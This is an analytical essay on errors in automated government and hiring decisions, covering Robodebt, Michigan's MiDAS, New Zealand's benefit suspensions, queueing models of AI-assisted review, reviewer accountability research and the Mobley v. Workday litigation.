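What an agency does when people don't reply can matter more than the accuracy of its software. Suppose an agency sends letters to 100,000 people who owe nothing, and 60% do not reply, as in the Australian pilots. Of the 40,000 who do, 90% clear themselves. The agency raises 64,000 false debts if it raises a debt against everyone who doesn't reply, compared with 4,000 if it closes their cases. Halving the number of wrong letters while still raising debts against people who don't reply would leave 32,000 false debts.

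If an agency closes every unanswered case, people who really were overpaid could keep the money by ignoring the letter. The older Australian process avoided both problems by having an officer investigate and get the payroll records. But at 20,000 files a year, staff would need three years to investigate the 60,000 unanswered letters in this example. Much of Robodebt's expected saving came from skipping that work. An agency that cannot investigate so many mismatches can send fewer letters, starting with the largest discrepancies, as the Australian department used to do.

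Penalties increase the harm from each error. In Michigan, a false finding of fraud could turn a US$1,000 overpayment into a US$5,000 debt. A difference between two income figures may suggest an overpayment, but it is not enough to justify a penalty because it does not show that the person lied or failed to report something.

Errors are harder to undo when an agency collects a debt before anyone has checked it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended pausing recovery while someone disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows it to continue. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was already delaying collection during fraud appeals by 2017 (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). But a pause protects only people who object. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about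 7% of the total. The agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody appealed. FOX 17 (2016) reported that claimants had meanwhile complained of garnished wages and seized tax refunds. The agency said it was refunding more than US$20.8 million, but a refund two years later does not make up for missing a rent payment.

### Automation that pays people

Going back to manual decisions would not have eliminated errors. Michigan's agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, but in the year to September 2016, judges still reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions in the cases they heard. That figure includes decisions unrelated to fraud, and it overstates the agency's overall error rate because people are more likely to appeal bad decisions and often bring new evidence to the hearing. Even so, it gives little reason to think the staff were reliable.

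Manual checks can also miss money that people owe. Some Australians in the class action first received debts based on averaged income, but when officials recalculated the debts from proper evidence, they found that these people owed at least as much as the government had collected. The older process, which covered 20,000 files a year, would probably have missed some of them. Governments have a legitimate interest in finding such overpayments, and comparing tax and benefit records is a sensible way to decide where to look.

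The same kind of record matching can also find people who aren't receiving benefits they qualify for. US states compare their lists of households receiving food benefits with school enrollment records. Schools then give the matched children free meals without requiring an application. This process, called direct certification, reaches children whose parents did not know about the program, could not complete the form or were embarrassed to ask.

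These matches can be wrong too, for example when a child's name is spelled differently in the two databases. But a child the software misses is no worse off than before, and the parents can still apply on paper. A child matched by mistake gets free lunches. If parents ignore the school's letter, their child still gets the meals, because the default here is to provide them.

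## What happens when reviewers cannot keep up?

An office with more cases than its staff can handle has to let some wait, check each one less carefully, or both. AI can draft a decision in seconds, but staff still have to review the draft and repair the damage if the review misses an error. Whether the queue gets shorter depends on how much staff time this work takes and how unevenly that time is spread across cases.

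### How a shorter average can lengthen the queue

In *Queue & AI*, Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo apply queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to this problem. They assume that producing a draft with AI takes almost no staff time and that a person then reviews it. Most drafts need no more work. But if an error passes review, the case can return as a complaint, an appeal or a correction, which may take far longer to handle than the review did.

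The average time a case waits before anyone starts work on it is

W = λq / [2C(C − λm)].

Here λ is the number of cases arriving per hour, and C is the number of staff hours available per hour. The mean staff time per case, including rework, is m. The mean square, q, is the average of the squared staff times, so a few very long cases raise it sharply. Two cases that take an hour each have a mean square of 1. If one took no time and the other took two hours, the mean would be the same but the mean square would be 2. As λm, the hours of work arriving per hour, approaches C, the wait grows without limit.

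Suppose 1.2 cases arrive per hour at an office with a capacity of 1, equivalent to one employee working continuously. By hand, a case takes 30 minutes on average, with a squared coefficient of variation of 0.25. That is the variance divided by the square of the mean, so the standard deviation here is 15 minutes. The mean square is 0.5² × 1.25 = 0.3125, and the average wait is

1.2 × 0.3125 / [2 × (1 − 0.6)] ≈ 0.47 hours, or 28 minutes.

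With AI, every case takes 12 minutes of review, and 4% come back needing five more hours. Average staff time falls to 24 minutes. But the mean square rises to 0.96 × 0.2² + 0.04 × 5.2² = 1.12, and the average wait becomes

1.2 × 1.12 / [2 × (1 − 0.48)] ≈ 1.29 hours, or 78 minutes.

A manager who tracked only staff time per case would report a 20% improvement, even though people in the queue waited nearly three times as long. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap the *variance wedge*.

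Failed cases are rare in this example, but they take up a quarter of the employee's time. A new case therefore has a one-in-four chance of arriving while the employee is working on a failed one, which will take another 2.6 hours on average. The table shows how the wait changes with the amount and type of rework.

| How the office handles cases | Average staff time | Mean square (hours²) | Average wait |
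|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 30 minutes | 0.31 | 28 minutes |
| With AI, 4% return for five hours | 24 minutes | 1.12 | 78 minutes |
| With AI, 2% return for five hours | 18 minutes | 0.58 | 33 minutes |
| With AI, 20% return for one hour | 24 minutes | 0.32 | 22 minutes |

Even with half as many failures, people would wait slightly longer than they did before AI. But if failures were five times as common and each took only an hour to fix, they would wait less. An office that cannot prevent more errors may gain a lot by finding them while they are still quick to correct.

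These numbers depend on several simplifications. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, and waits are longer if many arrive together, as after a mass mailing. It also treats the staff as a single worker who finishes each case, including any rework, before starting the next. A team of ten could keep handling new cases while one person repaired an old one, so the formula probably overstates the delay for large teams. Even the small office in the example could cut the wait for new cases to about two minutes by handing its failed cases to a second employee, which would take about a quarter of that person's time. The example also leaves out rework on manual cases, which a fair comparison would include because people make mistakes too.

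An office may not notice the problem if its records leave out the rework. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks cheaper than it is when the repairs fall on customers, other teams or a later reporting period. In the example, an office that logged only its reviews would record 12 minutes per case. Robodebt similarly shifted work to recipients, who had to find old payslips that compliance officers would previously have requested from employers.

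### When AI shortens the queue

The same tool could help a busier office. At about 1.86 cases an hour, manual and AI-assisted work in the example both produce an average wait of roughly four hours. Above that rate, the manual office is so close to capacity that saving six minutes per case matters more than the occasional five-hour repair.

At 2.2 cases an hour, manual work would require 66 minutes of staff time every hour, so the backlog would grow indefinitely. Using AI on every case would reduce this to 53 minutes and stop the growth, although the average wait would still be about ten hours. Using AI on just over 45% of cases would also stop the growth, but waits would be extremely long because the office would have so little spare capacity.

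AI can relieve an overloaded office in this way only if review and expected rework together take less staff time than doing the case by hand. In the example, review and expected rework each take 12 minutes per case, for a total of 24. If 7% of cases came back instead of 4%, the total would be 33 minutes, and AI would make the overload worse no matter how quickly it produced drafts.

Using AI for only some cases does not avoid the trade-off if all cases are alike. At the original 1.2 cases an hour, if staff used AI for half of them, the average wait would be 56 minutes, between the manual and AI-assisted waits. Combining the two methods could work better if staff can tell in advance which cases the AI handles well.

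### Why overloaded reviewers might check less

Bartolucci and Vivo also ask how long a reviewer should spend on each draft. After a quick look, the reviewer estimates the probability π that the draft contains an error. Spending r hours on review reduces that probability to πe^(−κr), where κ measures how effective the reviewer is. An error that gets through causes a loss K. Each hour of review carries a penalty θ, which reflects how much it delays the other cases in the queue.

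A reviewer who wants to minimize the combined cost, θr + Kπe^(−κr), should skip every draft whose risk is at or below

π* = θ / (κK)

and spend (1/κ) ln(π/π*) hours on each of the others. When the queue gets longer, θ rises. The reviewer should then skip more drafts and spend less time on the rest.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, more of the incoming drafts look risky, which adds to the reviewers' work and raises the threshold π* from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of error would get half an hour of review before the change and none afterwards. For a draft with a 60% chance of error, review would fall from 52 minutes to 18, and the draft would still have a one-in-three chance of being wrong when it left the office.

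The reviewers in this result know the risk and still check less because time spent on one draft delays the others, so the result doesn't depend on automation bias. If real reviewers behave this way, telling them to be more careful will do little unless the office also reduces the queue. If the office counts only its own correction costs in K and leaves out the applicant's losses from a wrong decision, it will check too little even when it isn't busy.

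This is a theory with assumed numbers, and it needs field tests. Alert fatigue in hospitals looks similar, but staff may ignore alerts because so many are false rather than because they are short of time. The best evidence comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This suggests that time pressure weakens review, but the pressure came from promotions rather than a growing queue. A more direct test would compare how long the same reviewers spend on similar cases, and how many errors they catch, on busy and quiet days.

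### When volume grows faster than accuracy

The number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls, as in the earlier example of the office that automated its decisions. Limited review capacity makes this worse. Suppose a model gets 4% of 1,000 cases a week wrong, and staff have time to review them all and catch 60% of the errors. Sixteen errors get through, assuming reviewers introduce no new ones. A better model gets only 2% wrong, but the number of cases rises to 3,000 while staff can still review only 1,000. If they still catch 60% of the errors in the cases they review, 48 errors get through. The model's error rate would have to fall to about 0.7% to bring that number back to 16.

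Naito generalizes this argument to patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to write. Submissions can grow by a percentage each year, while hiring usually adds a roughly constant number of reviewers. If so, submissions eventually exceed what reviewers can handle, however much spare capacity an institution starts with. If the workload grows by 30% a year and staffing is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth in submissions, for example by limiting how many each person can make, delays it longer.

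Patent filings show signs of such growth. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and trade publications linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. However, one month's jump does not establish a trend. Naito does not apply the argument to AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls its caseload. Benefits agencies can also limit how many people they check, but employers have less control over how many people apply for a job.

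The argument also fails if review capacity grows as quickly as the workload, which AI tools for reviewers might make possible. Naito replies that a person accountable for a decision must still verify any AI that checks it. That justifies measuring how often the AI checker fails, but it does not show that a person must read every case. An organization that knew its checker's failure rate on realistic cases could assign reviewers only to the cases the checker handles badly.

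### New Zealand's annual benefit checks

In March 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development began checking each year whether about 330,000 people were receiving the right payments. The checks cover several kinds of support, including help with disability and housing costs. Work and Income's *Confirming your circumstances* describes the process. The ministry sends each recipient a partly completed form, online or by post, to correct and return by a due date. Software processes online forms that report no change. Staff handle all paper forms and any online forms that report a change, and they may ask for documents or an appointment.

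If the recipient does not respond in time, payments stop automatically. These suspensions followed fixed rules, so the failures are evidence about rules and staff capacity, not about model error.

According to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), the ministry had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. Staff therefore had about 2.4 times as many changes to assess as expected for the same number of replies. Only about 46% of forms came back online, as Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports from the review. But even if everyone had replied online, software could have decided only about a fifth of the cases, compared with the two-thirds that the forecast implied.

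A computer fault added to the workload. The ministry's online service failed to send some emails telling people they had new letters, so more of them contacted staff directly. Delays can create work in the same way, because people who hear nothing call to ask what has happened.

When more work arrives than staff can finish, the backlog grows. Suppose an office receives 800 forms a week that need staff attention and can process 500. After ten weeks, 3,000 forms are waiting, and a new one will wait about six weeks. Someone who returns a form four weeks before the due date will then miss the deadline because staff won't reach it in time.

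*Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (Crimp, 2026) reports that New Zealand's ministry did not check some people's paperwork in time, so the suspension rule stopped their payments. These people had answered the ministry, unlike those whom the Australian and Michigan agencies penalized for not answering.

The ministry counted two groups whose payments it had suspended because of the backlog:

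- 2,460 people on a main benefit, with average arrears of NZ$390
- 11,990 people receiving supplementary assistance, with average arrears of NZ$140

These figures overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Some people lost nothing because their payments were restored before the next one was due, but at least one person on a main benefit was owed almost NZ$3,000. The total may also be incomplete, since the Otago Daily Times article *More beneficiaries may have had payments wrongly suspended* reported that the ministry would not say how many more people might be affected.

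Staff had to check about 51,000 client files one by one because existing records could not show who had lost money because of the backlog. Meanwhile, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon told Parliament he was confident no beneficiaries had lost payments because of processing delays. Luxon apologized for the suspensions on 28 August but maintained that his statement had been correct at the time.

The ministry had cleared the backlog by mid-August and assigned more staff to the checks. It expects the checks to take less time in later years, because people's records will be more up to date. In *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis* (2026), Labour, the main opposition party, blamed rushed legislation and up to 700 job cuts at the ministry. The cuts could have reduced spare capacity, but the published findings do not show how much they contributed. The forecasting mistake was large enough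 to overwhelm an office that had planned its staffing carefully around the expected workload.

A more accurate forecast would have helped, and the ministry could have used a capacity simulation to test its staffing plan against a much higher share of changes. It could also have changed the rule so that returning a form kept payments going until staff read it. The backlog would then have delayed decisions without cutting off people who had replied. Some people who no longer qualified would have been paid for longer, but the ministry could have worked out what they owed once it read their forms. The review's four recommendations include better forecasting and closer monitoring after launch, but as Waatea News summarizes them, none would keep payments going when a form arrives.

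### The clause missing from the law

The other failure came from a gap in the law, which more staff would not have prevented. New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment helps older people and others on benefits with heating costs. The ministry intended most people on New Zealand Superannuation (the state pension) or the Veteran's Pension to keep this payment even if they did not complete the new check on time, but the law had no clause to protect it. A pensioner who missed the deadline for confirming a disability allowance could therefore lose the winter payment too.

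The ministry found that this affected 16,270 people, up from an earlier count of 14,862. Waatea News reports that arrears reached NZ$301.06 for an individual, NZ$418 for a couple and NZ$468.21 for people with a dependent child. The software had applied the law as written, so testers would have had to compare its decisions with what the policy was supposed to do, not just with the legislation, to find the mistake.

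Winter payments began on 28 April, and two days later an employee asked why the ministry had suspended them for some people going through the checks. Over the next three months, other employees, clients and the offices of members of Parliament raised similar questions. Each time, according to Waatea News, the answer was that the system was working as the law intended. The ministry handled the questions one at a time, and its senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, 15 weeks after the first query.

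The ministry has since restored the payments and paid the arrears. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026) reports that the ministry will not compensate people for the hardship they suffered in the meantime because the law does not authorize compensation for a wrongly suspended benefit.

An earlier drafting mistake in the rules for the same payment had the opposite effect. The 2017 legislation excluded some people the government had meant to cover, but the ministry paid them anyway, so the mistake left nobody without heating money in winter. According to the NZ Herald, 25,760 people received NZ$3.4 million they were not legally entitled to.

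## Does holding someone answerable reduce errors?

After a failure like New Zealand's, people want to know who should answer for it, which can mean several things. A supervisor may ask a reviewer to *justify* a decision by explaining their reasoning. Managers or the public may *blame* someone when a decision turns out badly. A person or organization may also be *legally liable*, meaning a court can order them to pay for the harm.

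The duty to explain an error, the blame for it and the duty to compensate for it can fall on different people. In the food-benefits example, a supervisor could ask the worker who confirmed the misread pay stub to explain why, a newspaper could blame the caseworker who cut the payment, and a court could order the state to compensate the household. Expecting to explain their reasoning gives people a reason to check the evidence, but fear of blame gives them a reason to choose whatever will look safest afterwards.

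### Having to justify a decision

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or recommended the wrong action. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors than students who were not accountable, both in following wrong advice and in missing problems the aid had not reported. Accountability for a narrower goal, such as responding quickly, did not bring the same benefit.

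A benefits agency that questions its reviewers about how many files they clear each day is holding them accountable for speed, and should not expect them to catch more wrong outputs as a result.

The benefit may not carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Professional pilots already answer for their passengers' safety, so an instruction from a researcher may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of the instruction, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But this pattern emerged only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

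Accountability may have a larger effect in everyday work. Penda Health's clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after learning how they compared with their peers, although Penda changed the software at the same time.

### When the AI's answer stays on file

A record of the model's output makes it easier to question the reviewer later. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested whether such a record affects what radiologists decide in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer.

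In three of the sessions, the radiologists also saw results that they thought came from AI. The researchers had made 12 of the 90 results wrong, labeling four patients with cancer "normal" and eight without cancer "abnormal". Depending on the session, they told the radiologists that the AI results would be kept in the patient's file or deleted. In one of the sessions where results would be kept, the display also showed a box around the suspicious area. The table shows the error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

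| Session | Cancers missed | Patients without cancer sent for a scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results increased the radiologists' errors more than keeping those results on file did. When the radiologists thought the AI result would stay on file, they sent more patients without cancer for scans, a statistically significant difference. They also missed more cancers, but that gap could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when there is a record of what it found.

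These percentages come from very few decisions. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had guessed that they might be studying the readers' behavior. That left 20 readings of missed cancers and 40 of false alarms in each session, so the significant difference amounts to about two readings. The session with boxes always came last, so practice could explain some of its better results. All the radiologists worked at one site, and none of them risked a lawsuit. In every session, they also expected the researchers to compare their performance with their colleagues', so the study did not test them without any accountability.

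Even if the effect is real, deleting AI results to counter it would create other problems, because the hospital could no longer calculate its catch rate or trace a fault that affected many patients. In Allegheny County, researchers could compare the faulty risk scores with the correct ones only because they knew which scores the workers had seen.

### Defensive decisions

Radiologists may have good reason to worry about disagreeing with AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked US adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both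 versions. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to make them more lenient toward the radiologist. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so their verdicts could differ.

A radiologist who expects this treatment may order a scan whenever the AI flags something, even when they see no medical need for one.

Accountability often makes people work harder and decide better, according to research summarized by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. But it can worsen decisions when people start to anticipate what someone else wants.

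Defensive reviewers can also err by overruling the model too often. In the earlier example, a model got 5% of 10,000 cases wrong, and reviewers who caught 60% of its errors and spoiled 2% of its correct outputs left 390 errors. Suppose a scandal over missed errors makes them much more suspicious, so that they catch 80% of the model's errors but spoil 5% of its correct outputs. They now leave 575 errors, more than the 500 the model would have made alone. That could be worthwhile if the errors they catch are much more serious than the ones they add, as a missed cancer is more serious than an extra scan. It would not be if all the errors were of the same kind, such as wrongly reduced benefits.

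### Blame without the power to prevent the error

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to get the blame, even if that person had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator becomes a *moral crumple zone* by absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

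One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, yet many accounts blamed the operators. Similarly, in Karraz and Shahin's lung-nodule example, the hospital records the software's miss as the radiologist's oversight.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they rely on a kind of oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot do well. A reviewer's presence can make a faulty system look safe and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human review works. Under this proposal, the public could then examine and approve the plan before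 the agency adopts it.

Review can work when staff have time, evidence and authority, as Allegheny's call workers did. Threatening Robodebt officers with blame would not have corrected the debts, because the officers were reportedly not allowed to use the evidence that disproved them.

To decide who should answer for an error, an organization can first ask what the reviewer could have done with the time, evidence and authority available. If a reviewer had four minutes for a file that takes twenty, the manager who set the caseload is the better person to hold answerable. Having the power to prevent errors is not enough on its own either, since officials pressed ahead with Robodebt despite legal warnings.

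### Why vigilance costs more as models improve

Even reviewers who have the time and authority to check need a reason to do it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), use an economic model to show that keeping human supervisors vigilant can cost more as AI becomes more accurate. When errors are rare, checking seldom changes the result, so a good result is weak evidence that anyone checked.

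A simplified example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose checking a case properly takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort and catches 80% of the model's errors, while a reviewer who doesn't check catches none. The agency can't see who checks, so it pays a bonus for every case that turns out right.

If the model is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of earning the bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to make the effort worthwhile. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, checking raises the chance by 0.8 points, and the bonus must be at least $125. The agency pays the bonus on almost every case, so the more accurate model makes review about ten times as expensive. Review would then be worth its cost only if each missed error did about $15,600 of harm, compared with about $150 for the less accurate model.

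Punishment costs the agency less, but the penalty for letting an error through would also have to rise, from $12.50 to $125, to motivate the same effort. A larger penalty gives reviewers more reason to make defensive decisions, and it falls on careful reviewers too, because even they miss 20% of errors.

The agency could instead pay for each error a reviewer catches. The reward per catch would still have to rise to $125, but catches would be ten times rarer, so the expected cost would stay at $1 per case. However, reviewers would then have a reason to object to correct outputs, so the agency would need someone to verify their catches. The agency could also plant known errors to give reviewers more to find. All these calculations assume reviewers care only about money, but many, like the pilots who already felt accountable, probably check partly because they think it is their job.

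### Can a vendor be liable as an employer?

An organization can be liable for harm to someone it never meets. In hiring, the *deployer* is the employer that uses software on applicants, and the *vendor* is the company that supplies it. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, could help decide when a US vendor is liable for discrimination.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's hiring platform and that all of them rejected him. One rejection allegedly arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests that no person made the decision. Workday denies wrongdoing and said in a statement that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

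The discrimination laws at issue in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin (2024) agreed that the complaint did not adequately allege that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not show that Workday finds workers for employers. But the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have given it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The complaint plausibly alleged that Workday's software rejected applicants and did not simply apply criteria the employers had set.

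Lin illustrated the problem with a hypothetical vendor knowingly selling a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor's customers don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let the case continue on *disparate impact*, the theory that a practice unlawfully disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore did not establish that Workday's software discriminated or that employers had delegated their decisions to it.

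### The 2026 rulings

In May 2025, Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim in a *collective action*, a lawsuit that people with similar claims can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a low standard, close to asking whether the claim was plausible. Its immediate effect was to let the court notify possible members.

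Workday then tried to narrow the case. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that in March 2026 Lin rejected the company's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Lin dismissed the California claims but let the plaintiffs try again. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

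The amended California claims survived in June. Lin held that an agent is directly liable under California law for its own conduct (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*), so Workday's liability does not depend on its customers' liability. A vendor in this position has a stronger reason to find its model's errors, since it cannot rely on each employer to answer for them.

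On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's main arguments:

- For most people in the collective, there is no evidence that the disputed AI features ever scored or screened them.
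- Each customer decides whether to turn the features on and how to configure them, and its own recruiters decide whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data obtained for the case did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

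These are arguments, not findings. The claim about matching outcomes is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no answer. A feature could make older applicants' chances much worse and still leave most of them with the same outcome at both groups of employers. The argument that customers use the features differently is stronger, because the same model error will harm applicants at an employer that rejects everyone with a low score but not at one that ignores the scores.

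Lin has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027. If Workday wins the motion on the age collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually, and many would probably give up.

### Who holds the evidence?

Applicants have had trouble getting the data that could settle these arguments. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data because it had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Some employers the plaintiffs had approached told them to ask Workday instead. The judge encouraged the parties to work together on this, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

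The same ruling let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tested for bias. But the plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports on its own workforce, since the company uses the same tools in its hiring.

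Fear of liability can encourage a company to test its model but keep the results secret. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. The advice is sensible for a defendant, but following it could leave an employer unaware of an error its vendor has already found.

### Connecticut rules out an excuse

Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* describes a law enacted on May 27, 2026. Since October 1, an employer accused of discrimination under state law cannot use the fact that it relied on an automated tool as a defense. Applicants still have to prove that the employer discriminated. The rule may change few outcomes, because US courts had already said that employers cannot avoid responsibility by delegating discriminatory practices to someone else, but it does discourage employers from treating a vendor's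 software as a legal defense.

Under the law, a court or the state's human rights commission hearing a discrimination case may also consider an employer's efforts to prevent bias, including the quality, recency and results of its tests and how the employer responded to them. *Connecticut’s AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* (Schwartz, 2026) stresses that good tests do not guarantee protection. Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* reads the clause as requiring, not just permitting, consideration of this evidence, and quotes wording that also covers a "lack of evidence" of testing. An employer that keeps its results secret could therefore look much like one that never tested.

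An employer often depends on its vendor for this information. The law requires vendors to give employers what they need to comply with its rules on automated hiring tools. From October 2027, those rules will include written notices to applicants. But King and Ray, in *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment*, point out that the law does not list what information vendors must generate. An employer could still be liable for discrimination by a tool whose errors the vendor never measured.

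## Why do some errors persist for months or years?

An organization that does not test its system for errors has to learn about them from appeals, later events that contradict a prediction, or staff overruling the system unusually often. All of these signals can look reassuring while the same error continues.

### Why appeals undercount errors

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. If 5% of the people who received wrong decisions appeal, and all of them win, the agency sees 50 reversals. That is 0.5% of its decisions, but the true error rate is 10%. The success rate of appeals overstates the error rate, since every appellant won although 90% of the agency's decisions were correct.

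Reversals can also fall without any drop in errors. If the agency's letters became more confusing and only 2% of the people affected appealed, the agency would see 20 reversals instead of 50 and might conclude that its decisions had improved.

The gap was much larger at Michigan's unemployment agency. Appeals resolved only about 7% of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period, so even if claimants had won every case, the agency would have counted errors in only about 7% of findings. When the agency later reviewed the findings nobody had appealed, it reversed about 44,100 of them, or 65% of all the fraud findings from that period. Missing evidence may explain some of those reversals, but probably not the whole gap.

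Some of the people harmed are also less likely to appeal than others. For example, Robodebt letters often went to old addresses, so people who had left the benefit system probably appealed less often.

This can distort comparisons between groups. If 500 of the 1,000 wrong decisions affect people with advisers, 8% of whom appeal, and 500 affect people without advisers, 2% of whom appeal, the agency sees 40 reversals in the first group and 10 in the second. It might conclude that its model works better for people without advisers, even though both groups received the same number of wrong decisions.

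Some errors produce almost no appeals. A household that receives too much money has little reason to complain, and job applicants wrongly rejected by software rarely find out. Even a successful appeal may correct only one case, as when Australian tribunal members rejected income averaging and the department kept using it.

### When acting on a prediction hides whether it was right

When people act on a prediction, they can change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. Later events can therefore be an unreliable test of the prediction, even though they do not depend on anyone complaining.

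*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will live at least six months, and treats only patients with good prospects. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumors. But these tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients radiotherapy would have helped.

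The invented numbers below show why the hospital might not notice. They are based on 100 patients of each type and the assumption that radiotherapy extends survival only for those with fast-growing tumors.

| Tumor | Predicted chance of surviving six months | Survivors if the hospital treats everyone | Survivors if it treats only slow-growing tumors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
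| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for sepsis models, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 (counting ties as half). The model separates the two groups better because the hospital's policy lowered survival among low-scoring patients. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised AUC by more than 0.1.

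A falling AUC can be good news for the same reason. If a model identifies patients at high risk of a heart attack and treatment prevents many of those heart attacks, high-risk patients' outcomes start to resemble everyone else's and the model looks worse. Interpreting a change in AUC therefore requires knowing whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

| Treated before launch | Treated after launch | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
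|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive these results for a simple setting with two groups of patients, whose proportions stay the same after launch. Real hospitals have more varied patients and rarely treat everyone or no one, so hospitals can't use the table as a test. The results are still a good reason not to judge a deployed model by AUC alone.

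### Retraining on the results

The hospital in the example could notice a problem by comparing predicted survival with actual survival. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, and only 20% did. But if the hospital then retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict 20%, which would match the outcomes and give the hospital more reason to withhold treatment.

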